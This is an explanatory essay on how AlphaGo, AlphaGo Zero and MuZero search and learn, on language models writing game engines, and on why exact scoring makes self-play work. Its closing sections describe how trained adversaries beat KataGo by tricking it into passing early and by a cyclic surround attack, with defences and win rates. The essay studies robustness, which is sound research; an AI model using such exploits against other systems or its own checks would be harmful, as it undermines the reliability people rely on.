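The equal mix probably worked because the two evaluators make different errors. The value network gives an imprecise estimate of how strong players would finish the game, while a rollout gives the exact score of a game finished by weak players. Averaging two estimates halves the mean squared error if their errors are the same size and uncorrelated. The published tournament includes no unequal mixes, so it doesn't show whether 0.5 was the best setting.

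Rollouts alone did better than the value network alone, which is surprising because the network was more accurate on individual positions. One possible explanation is that a search averages many rollouts, which removes much of their random error, while the value network may repeat the same error across many similar positions. The versions also used the hardware differently, so the ratings partly measure speed. The difference between the two is also less certain than the ratings suggest. At a gap of 239 Elo, the stronger version should win about 80% of the time, but it won 61% of the games between them.

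The policy network mattered as much as the evaluators. Removing it lowered the full program's rating by 813 Elo. Playing without search, the policy network won 78% of its games against a version that searched using rollouts but had neither large network.

Adding hardware to AlphaGo helped less and less. A distributed version with 176 GPUs had a rating of 3,140, and using 280 GPUs added only 28 points. AlphaGo also evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Its networks made each evaluation require more computation but let the program choose better positions to evaluate.

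### AlphaGo Zero's simpler search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. It takes a position and returns move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result.

The selection rule is the same as before. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree at once and evaluates it with the network. The network's move probabilities become the priors for the next moves, and the program backs up the value estimate along the path. It uses no rollouts and no temporary priors from a faster policy. The scoring rule still applies when a simulation reaches the end of the game, but otherwise the search depends entirely on the network's estimates.

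This worked partly because the network was much better. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games and used each in AlphaGo Zero's search. Switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The value estimates also came from better games, because AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of its training games, whereas the 2016 program's value network learned from games that the self-play policy played without search.

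They rated the program in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network and training as AlphaGo Zero but kept rollouts, and it was rated 327 points lower. Master also started from human games and used hand-written input features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rollouts.

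### What the network does and what the search adds

AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without any lookahead, was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran a full search on 176 GPUs. The network was rated 89 Elo points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan. A single evaluation of the network per move was therefore enough to play at a professional level. Adding search raised the program's rating by 2,130 points, far above the level of human players.

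The exact size of that gap is hard to verify. According to the Elo formula, the network without search would beat the full program about once in 211,000 games. No practical match could measure a rate that low, so the figure depends on results against players of intermediate strength and on the assumption that a single number can describe each player's strength.

KataGo, a later open-source Go program, shows a similar division. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that its network without search was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. Searching with 8 playouts per move added about 325 points, and 512 playouts added about 1,762, enough to put it well above any human. (In KataGo, a playout is one pass of the tree search, not a game played to its end.) These figures are rough because they come from a chain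 of comparisons between programs.

The same paper compared several KataGo networks with different amounts of search. Ratings rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits. The curves for stronger networks were higher but similar in shape, which suggests that, within the range tested, the gain from extra search did not depend much on the network's strength.

In chess, some networks now play at human master level without a tree search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) studied the strongest of these, a network from the Leela project that learned to imitate how a tree search distributes its visits. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the correct move was its second choice. PUCT gives such a move a substantial bonus, so a search would probably examine it and could find that it wins.

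Miłosz and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such networks' ratings. Another chess network that plays without tree search was rated 2,895 against humans in fast online games but 2,299 in a tournament against chess programs.

A program's rating alone does not show how much the network and the search each contributed. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) notes that in programs like AlphaGo Zero, the search chooses the moves during play and also produces the data that trains the network. Testing the network alone shows what it has learned, but part of that came from earlier searches. The 2,130-point gap therefore measures only what search added during play, because the network reached its own rating of 3,055 by learning from games in which a search had chosen every move.

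## Which parts AlphaGo Zero left hand-built, and whether a machine can write them

AlphaGo Zero learned its policy and its position evaluator from its own games, but people wrote everything around them. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built in. They count an item if somebody would have to replace it before the program could learn a different game, which gives four:

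| Built-in knowledge | What it did |
|---|---|
| The exact rules | Gave the search the legal moves, the position after each move and the score of any game it followed to the end |
| Tromp-Taylor scoring | Decided who had won a finished game, both in training and inside the search |
| The grid | Fixed the network's input as a 19-by-19 image and its output as 361 points plus a pass |
| The symmetries of the board | Let the program rotate and reflect positions, and treat Black and White alike |

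The rules also shaped the network's input. The input includes the last eight positions because Go forbids some moves that repeat an earlier position, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal. It also includes the colour of the player to move because White receives extra points (komi) for moving second, and these are not visible on the board.

Silver and colleagues also left out a rule that earlier Go programs used, which stopped them from filling their own eyes. An eye is an empty point enclosed by one player's stones, and a player who fills their own eyes can lose the whole group of stones around them. AlphaGo Zero could play any legal move, so it had to learn to avoid these moves.

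### Scoring a board that nobody has finished

Human players stop when they agree that nothing is left to fight over. They also agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those before counting. Under Chinese rules, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround.

Suppose both players pass in this position on a five-by-five board, where B is Black and W is White:

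```
5  . . B W .
4  . B B W .
3  . W B W .
2  . B B W .
1  . . B W .
   a b c d e
```

The white stone on b3 is dead, because Black can capture it even if White moves first. Two human players would remove it and count 15 points for Black and 10 for White. To score the game the same way, a program would have to work out that the stone is dead by estimating how play would continue. Human scoring therefore depends on a position evaluator. GNU Go's programmers had spent years writing one by hand, and an untrained network has none.

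Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor devised, remove that judgement. Every stone on the board counts for its owner. An empty point counts for a player if a path through neighbouring empty points leads from it to that player's stones and not to the opponent's. Nobody removes dead stones. Ignoring komi, the rule gives these scores:

| Position | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
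| As shown | 7 | 11 | White |
| After Black plays a3 and captures the stone | 15 | 10 | Black |
| As shown, but without the stones on c1 and d1 | 6 | 5 | Black |

In the first position, the seven empty points on the left touch both the white stone and Black's stones, so they count for neither player. In the third, the border is open along the bottom row, and every empty point connects to both colours. Human rules don't settle the score there, because the players are supposed to close the border before they stop.

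Boards like the third are common early in training. A network with random weights may pass at any time, or play on until the driver code stops the game at 722 moves (twice the number of points on the board). Silver and colleagues say they chose Tromp-Taylor scoring because games can end with unresolved borders, and human scores are not well defined for such boards.

However, the rule can produce a winner whom no experienced player would accept, as it does in the first position. A program trained on it has to capture dead stones before it passes. Silver and colleagues played their tournaments and matches under Chinese rules, which give the same result once the dead stones are gone. Other researchers later beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early under Tromp-Taylor rules.

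### The code that ran the training

The list of Go knowledge leaves out a lot of driver code that would also work for other games. This code generated games, trained the network on them and tested each new version, all in parallel.

To keep the games varied, the code chose the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to the search's visits, and after that played the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search:

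P = 0.75p + 0.25η

Here p is the network's probability for a move and η is the noise. Because of the noise, the search might try any legal move, but could still reject it.

Every 1,000 training steps, the code saved a copy of the network and played it against the best version so far. The copy had to win more than 55% of 400 games before it could generate training data. If the two were equally strong, the copy would win 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would reach the required 221 wins only about 2% of the time. A network that would win 60% of games in the long run would pass about 98% of the time, and one that would win 52% only about 11%. Training continued from the latest network whether or not it had passed, so small improvements were not lost. DeepMind later dropped the test in AlphaZero, a version of the program that also learned chess and shogi, so the test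 was useful but not necessary.

The code also let the program resign games that looked hopeless, to save computing time. This weakens the claim that the rules decided every training game. When the search's estimate fell below a threshold, the player resigned and lost, so the result came from the network's own evaluation. If the network wrongly rated a type of position as lost, the program could have kept resigning there and training on the defeats. To guard against this, the code turned off resignation in 10% of games, played them to the end and scored them exactly. It used those games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would have been in games the player could have won.

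### The dispute over "tabula rasa"

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the abilities of any person or machine as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to it. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, the board and its symmetries from the start. It also had tree search, which it did not learn, and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board.

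Much of Marcus's list matches the paper's own. The paper leaves out tree search because it would also work for other games, while Marcus includes it because programmers put it there. He also claims that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to this built-in structure. He compares it with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no game rules, no tree search and no game-specific input beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus assumes that the Atari program could not have learned to play Go at the highest level, which is plausible, but he had no experiment to cite. Better evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero itself, which was 2,130 Elo points weaker without its search.

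Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew a different lesson. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, his October 2017 post, returns to an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world ("foom"). As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson thought that general architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. Yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, was simpler than its predecessor, and came from one laboratory. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky grants that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which self-play is possible.

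Hanson replied within days. He agreed that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but placed it in a long line of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions with linear regression. He granted that architecture matters a great deal within such a tool, but argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of many tools, and that the main difficulty there is managing the detail. Hanson had never claimed that all the simple tools had been found, so he learned little from the discovery of one more. His main question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that already have such breadth, such as the human brain, and he accepted that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

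In an experiment that bears on Yudkowsky's argument, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Human examples were therefore unnecessary in Go, and even a handicap. But AlphaGo Zero discarded only knowledge of how to play well. It kept an exact, human-written definition of winning, so the result is weak evidence about fields that have no such definition. Hanson's point about breadth also stands, because a program that plays one game cannot show how many tools a broad system needs.

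Later systems offer more evidence on breadth. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, because a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison of the two men's predictions, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and notes that Hanson had conceded part of the point by 2011. Both examples count against hand-entered knowledge, but they do not settle the original disagreement about how fast one system could pull ahead of all the others.

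### MuZero learns its own simulator

DeepMind's next program removed one of the largest items on the list. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which searches without using the rules to work out what its moves lead to. It has three learned functions:

- The representation function turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
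- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a board.

MuZero looks three moves ahead by applying the dynamics function three times and evaluating the resulting hidden state. Its tree search is otherwise much like AlphaGo Zero's. A hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, values and good moves. It doesn't have to resemble a board, and it may be impossible to tell from it where the stones are.

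The training data came from real games. The code took a recorded position, gave the model the next five moves that the players had actually made, and compared its predictions with what had happened. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimised

Σ [error(u, r) + error(z, v) + error(π, p)]

where the sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. The predicted reward is r, the predicted value is v and the predicted move probabilities are p. In a board game, u and z both come from the final result: u is the reward at that step, which is zero until the last move, and z is the result itself. The third target, π, is the share of visits that the search gave to each move.

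MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. Its learned model of Go was trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but MuZero still played as well as a program using the real rules when both searched for 10 seconds. In the Atari games, extra search helped less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, possibly because the learned model was less accurate for those games.

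DeepMind's announcement, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), has "without rules" in its full title. That describes the inside of the search. The games themselves still ran on ordinary engines:

| Task | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the real position | Rules | Rules |
| Legal moves deeper in the search | Rules | Learned: the policy stops suggesting moves that never occur |
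| Position after an imagined move | Rules | Learned |
| Value of an unfinished position | Learned | Learned |
| Result of a game that ends inside the search | Rules | Learned |
| Result of a real game | Rules | Rules |
| Tree search | Hand-written | Hand-written |

Marcus had predicted that a program for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier ones. MuZero needed less knowledge of the games than AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the tree search that he had emphasised. It also had to play millions of games in a real environment, because a learned simulator can replace the rules in planning but cannot establish who actually won.

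### Language models that write the engine

MuZero's model of a game is a set of weights that nobody can read. A language model can instead write the game engine as ordinary code. Lehrach and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of each game's rules and five recorded games of random play. They used each recorded move to test the code's predictions of the next state, the reward and whether the move was legal.

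First drafts of the code often failed. The system kept several versions and chose which one to repair next, favouring those that passed many tests or had received few repair attempts. It stopped when one version passed every test or the budget ran out. A standard tree search then used the finished engine to play the game, running 1,000 simulations per move.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten games, five of them with hidden information. They had invented four of the ten so that the model could not have seen them before. The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in every game except Hand of War, one of the invented card games. In the five games without hidden information, the agent also played about as well as a search that used the real engine, which is good evidence that the code was right.

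Some of the nine successes are less impressive than others. Gemini loses if it fails to give a valid move in time, so some of the wins reflect its trouble with the rules rather than the agent's skill. This was especially true of gin rummy, where the agent won with a faulty engine. After 500 calls to the language model, the engine still got roughly a fifth to a quarter of the test moves wrong, probably because the game's scoring is complicated.

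Lehrach and colleagues had to choose the position evaluators by tournament. The evaluators improved play in two games, a version of noughts and crosses and a bargaining game, and made no clear difference in the others. Without an evaluator, the search averaged the results of ten random playouts. Gemini could write down the rules of a game far more reliably than what makes a position good.

The recorded games came from an existing, correct engine. Serapio and colleagues tried to do without one. They had a large language model write example playthroughs from the rules, then used these to test engines and to train a small model, with 3 billion weights, to write engines. On seven games kept out of training, the small model's score for following the rules rose from 8.5% to 14.4%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 33.8%. Newer models write much better code, so these figures no longer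 show what is possible. The method still has a weakness, because the playthroughs may be wrong and a correct engine could then lose marks. Serapio and colleagues also did not test whether a program could play well using the engines.

### How an engine can pass every test and still lose

Recorded games cover only the situations that come up in them. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) built a case in which this matters, using one of the games Lehrach and colleagues invented, a small version of chess in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak in which the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 moves.

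Random players usually blunder a general long before then, so the tiebreak decides only about 2.5% of their games, compared with about half of games between competent players. An engine without the tiebreak can therefore match every recorded move and still produce the wrong ending for a typical serious game.

If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that N recorded games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. The expected damage is then

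danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

where the play cost is how much a player loses by not knowing the rule. With r = 0.025 and 40 recorded games, the chance of missing the tiebreak is about 36%. With 200 games it falls to 0.6%. But if a rule came up once in 10,000 random games, 200 recordings would still miss it 98% of the time.

To measure how much a missing rule weakens play, Aguilar Martín wrote two engines by hand that differed only in the tiebreak. Two players, one using each engine, each played 2,400 games against an opponent with the correct engine. The player with the correct engine scored 0.495 per game and the one without the tiebreak scored 0.404, so leaving out that rule lowered the score by about nine points per hundred games.

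He then had a language model write engines from a rulebook that left out the tiebreak. Nine of the 20 engines passed all their tests, and in all nine cases the recorded games happened to include no tiebreak wins. Players using these nine engines scored 0.345, when an even match would have given 0.499. The missing rule alone doesn't explain a loss this large, so the engines probably had other faults. With the full rulebook, all 20 engines passed and their players scored 0.471.

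The models Aguilar Martín tested could translate a written rule into code, but they did not work out the tiebreak rule from the games, even when he supplied more moves that showed it being applied.

The result depends on a rule that is rare in random play but important in good play, and Aguilar Martín had to look for one. In small games with complete rulebooks, he found no engine that passed the tests and then misled the search. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 reachable positions, so he could check them all, and the engine was right in every one.

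Choosing better test games can help expose faults. In Beacon, a game with hidden information that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty function for inferring the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the program using it then lost every match. When he replaced one random game with a game played by a competent program, the function failed four checks. But the competent program needed a correct engine to play that game. Where no correct engine exists, somebody has to find the important situations another way.

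### Writing only the legality check

A language model can also write a smaller part of the driver code and choose the moves itself. In a 2025 chess competition between language models, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Flash wrote a function that checks whether a move is legal. During play, Flash proposes a move and tries again if the function rejects it.

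The model wrote the function by trial and error. Its code played moves in the real game until the game rejected one, and then the model received up to five of the failures and revised the code. A typical game took about 15 rounds of revision, and chess took 64. Flash's final code made no illegal moves in test runs of any of the 145 games. This measure counts only illegal moves that get through, so a checker that also rejected some good moves could still score perfectly.

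With the checker, Flash came out ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, winning 56% of all games to Pro's 38%. In 16 one-player games, Lou and colleagues went further and had Flash write a program that chose every move by itself. They scored each attempt as

H = 0.5 + 0.5r

where r is the final reward, from 0 to 1, and H is zero if the program makes an illegal move. The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2, choosing moves directly with its reasoning setting on high, earned 0.844. The programs also cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

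Lou and colleagues did not try this for two-player games, where a program usually has to search through the opponent's replies and so needs a simulator as well. In all their experiments, existing game code checked each move and supplied the reward, so Flash never had to define what counted as a legal move or a win. They also left out nine games in which players act by writing free text, such as Mafia, where players try to persuade each other whom to suspect. A legality check would rule out little in such a game, because almost anything a player writes is allowed.

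## Why an exact result makes self-play work, and what it leaves unprotected

The programs that wrote or learned parts of a game engine still got their rewards from an existing game. AlphaGo Zero depended on such rewards even more, because it learned good play only from its own search and the scores of finished games.

### Training on the search and the result

Silver and colleagues describe the training as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement then changes the policy to favour the moves with better estimates. AlphaGo Zero uses tree search for both:

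1. The program plays games against itself and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, the driver code stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π) and the final result for the player to move (z, which is +1 or −1).
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities (p) come closer to π and its value estimate (v) comes closer to z.
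4. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

Step 3 minimises the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives low probability to moves the search visited often. The third is the sum of the squares of the network's weights (θ), multiplied by c = 0.0001, which discourages large weights.

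Suppose a position has three legal moves, the network's value estimate is 0.2, and the player to move goes on to win:

| Move | Network's probability, p | Visits | Search's share, π | π − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 320 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the policy term is

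−(0.20 log 0.50 + 0.75 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.20) = 1.12

so the loss is 1.76, leaving out the term for the weights. The last column gives the direction and relative size of the push on each move's score, from which the network calculates its probabilities. If training moved the probabilities to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 and the value to 0.4, the loss would fall to 0.36 + 0.74 = 1.10. The policy term can't go below 0.69, which it reaches when p equals π.

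If the player had lost, z would be −1, the value term would be 1.44, and training would lower v. Training would still make move B more probable, because the search preferred B. This method gives each move its own target, whereas the self-play training of the 2016 AlphaGo used the final result to judge every move in the game.

One game is weak evidence about a position's value, so a single win should not move v all the way to +1. If the player wins 60% of the games from similar positions and loses the rest, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

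The search gives the network better move probabilities to copy. Without the game's result, the network's values could stop reflecting who wins, as Samuel's draughts scores could have done. If training moved v towards the search's own estimate instead of z, a network that valued every position at zero would have no error to correct, except where the search came close enough to the end of the game to apply the scoring rule. Information about who wins has to come from that rule. The network can learn it first for positions near the end, and searches that start earlier in the game can then use those values.

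In a one-player problem small enough to list every position, policy iteration always reaches an optimal policy. A neural network only approximates its two steps, so the guarantee no longer holds. Earlier work had suggested that self-play might cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned, but Silver and colleagues saw neither problem in AlphaGo Zero's training.

### Three days from random play

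The first full training run took about three days. The program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move, and the network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions drawn from recent games. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours its games showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups survive. It was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human players learn them early.

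AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per player. It ran on four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second training run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It produced the version rated 5,185, which beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

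Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games for comparison, and it predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network from the three-day run predicted 49.0% but played much better. The first network learned to match the move a person had chosen, whether or not it was good, while AlphaGo Zero's target came from a search that got stronger as the network did.

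The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. These figures are from the paper's table, but its text states the opposite. The comparison is not quite even, because the value term had only a hundredth of its usual weight in training on human games, to stop the network memorising results.

### What Go supplies

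This loop depends on several properties of the scoring rule, one of which is exactness. The loop could tolerate some random error. If a scorer recorded the wrong winner in a random 10% of games, a position with a true average result of 0.5 would appear to average 0.4. Better positions would still get better averages, but the program would need about 1.6 times as many games to tell close positions apart.

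An error that always favours the same kind of position is much more harmful. Suppose the scorer always counted a certain kind of dead group as alive. The network would learn to rate positions with such groups as won, and the search would steer towards them. Self-play would then produce more of these positions, so more training would make the problem worse.

The rule is also quick to apply. During the three-day run, the driver code had to score about 19 games a second. If a person had needed one minute to judge each game, the 4.9 million games would have taken about 40 years of full-time work. When scoring takes a lot of time or computation, a program has to learn from far fewer results or from a faster substitute.

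Tromp-Taylor scoring gives a result for any final board position, including the untidy ones that an untrained network produces. If a scorer worked only on games finished by competent players, the program would first have to learn to play well some other way, such as by copying human games.

Finally, a Go player cannot gain points by making a move look confident, because the score depends only on stones and territory. When a judge reads arguments, as in a debate between two models, a player may be able to win by influencing the judge instead of being right.

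Self-play also helps by keeping the opponent's strength matched to the learner's. A game between equal players has two equally likely results, so the result provides one bit of information. If one side wins 99% of the time, the average falls to 0.08 bits. An untrained network that played only world champions would lose every game, so it couldn't learn from the results which positions are better. A program trying to prove a theorem far beyond its ability has the same problem, because every attempt fails.

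A fixed opponent that starts at the right level soon becomes too easy, and the learner may pick up habits that work only against that opponent. *ARAC* (2025), which trains teams of agents in a simulated confrontation, uses self-play partly to avoid overfitting to scripted opponents. Its later policies beat its earlier ones more and more often, although those wins don't show how a policy would do against an unfamiliar style. A self-play opponent can also introduce new problems for the learner to solve. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) cites an experiment in simulated hide-and-seek, in which self-play led hiders and seekers to develop a succession of new strategies in response to each other.

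Self-play works best when one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, two copies of a program can settle on a private convention, and playing each other won't expose how fragile it is. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which players cook meals together. One policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The score fell because the policy relied on both players moving around each other clockwise and the partner didn't move that way, not because the partner simply refused to cook.

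### Where the improvement comes from

Most machine learning needs fresh data from the world. AlphaGo Zero generated its own, because a simulator that follows the rules of Go exactly can produce facts about the game using only computing time. Its three-day run involved more than a trillion simulations, at about 150 moves a game. The program didn't need to check them against anything outside the computer, because the value of a Go position depends only on the rules.

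By contrast, a simulator of a drug's effect on the body may leave out a reaction that nobody has discovered. Running it for longer only gives more detail about what its programmers assumed. MuZero's learned model could have had similar gaps, but the program kept playing real games that could correct the model.

This leads to an argument against training a model only on its own opinions. Suppose a language model writes answers, grades them itself and trains on the ones it graded highly. If W is some fact about the world, M is the model and D is the data it generates without outside help, then

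I(W; D) ≤ I(W; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, the generated data cannot contain more information about the world than the model already had. A model that has never seen the results of a drug trial could write and grade a thousand essays on whether the drug works without getting any closer to the results.

The reply is that a model can still improve by thinking for longer. Mutual information measures what someone could in principle work out from the model given unlimited time, not what the model can work out in one quick step. By that measure, even self-play in Go adds no information, because the rules already determine the value of every position. AlphaGo Zero's gains came from a huge amount of calculation. It searched for 0.4 seconds on each move, then trained its network to give a similar answer in a single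 evaluation, which let later searches start from a better guess.

A language model could do something similar by reasoning at length and then learning to reach the same conclusion directly. The reply is convincing for questions whose answers follow from what the model already knows, as in much of mathematics, but it does not help with the drug trial. Even where it applies, the longer reasoning has to be better than the quick answer, or the model has to be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Otherwise training may only strengthen its mistakes. In Go, the search uses the exact rules and the final result exposes bad value estimates, but a model that grades itself has neither check unless somebody supplies one.

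### How weak players beat KataGo

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an idealised form of self-play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. No opponent could exploit a program that had reached it. But real programs train only on a sample of positions, mostly ones that arise from their own style of play. If a pattern appeared in one self-play game in a million, it would have come up about five times in AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. An opponent who knew the program handled that pattern badly could aim for it in every game.

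*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a search for such patterns in KataGo. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary used much the same training method as AlphaGo Zero, with two main changes. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

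The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It built a small, secure territory in one corner and left a few stones scattered across the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as though the game were over, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for empty areas that also touched the adversary's stray stones, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

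KataGo blundered under the rules of the game it was playing. One could object that the attack exploits a scoring convention, since human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Some people also suggested that KataGo had passed because its developers had set it up to play under human rules, but the researchers had turned off its features for human-style passing. The rules they used were close to Tromp-Taylor and at least as common in KataGo's training as any other set, and the network's input specified which rules applied.

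Still, the trick is weak evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary use, because it worked only when KataGo used little or no search. When the researchers added a few lines of code to stop KataGo passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They next trained a new adversary against KataGo with this protection, and it found a weakness that has nothing to do with passing. As *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, outlines it, the adversary first lets KataGo surround a group of its stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. This simplified example shows part of a larger board. Black is the adversary, and Black's outer stones are safe:

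```
B B B B B B B
B W W W W W B
B W B B x W B
B W B . B W B
B W y B B W B
B W W W W W B
B B B B B B B
```

A group survives only while it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to one of its stones. White's ring has two, marked x and y. Even if White moves first and fills one of them, Black can capture all 16 stones by filling the other. A human player can see this by counting. In the real games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

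More search reduced the damage without removing it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the protection against early passing only in the first two rows. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the opponent's true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for such a weak opponent.

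The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary club players beat the adversary. An Elo rating cannot represent this loop. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and he also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when the professional Shin Jin-seo became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

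The scoring rule gave the correct result in all these games, including KataGo's losses. Such losses would have corrected the network's values if they had come up often enough in training, but an exact result corrects mistakes only in the positions that training reaches.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to supply the missing positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started partway through a cyclic attack. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply, and it lost all 50 games against one of the newer networks, even when that network searched with only 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, using a slight variation of the same attack.

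Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of training against an adversary that kept adapting. In the other, they replaced its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

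| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
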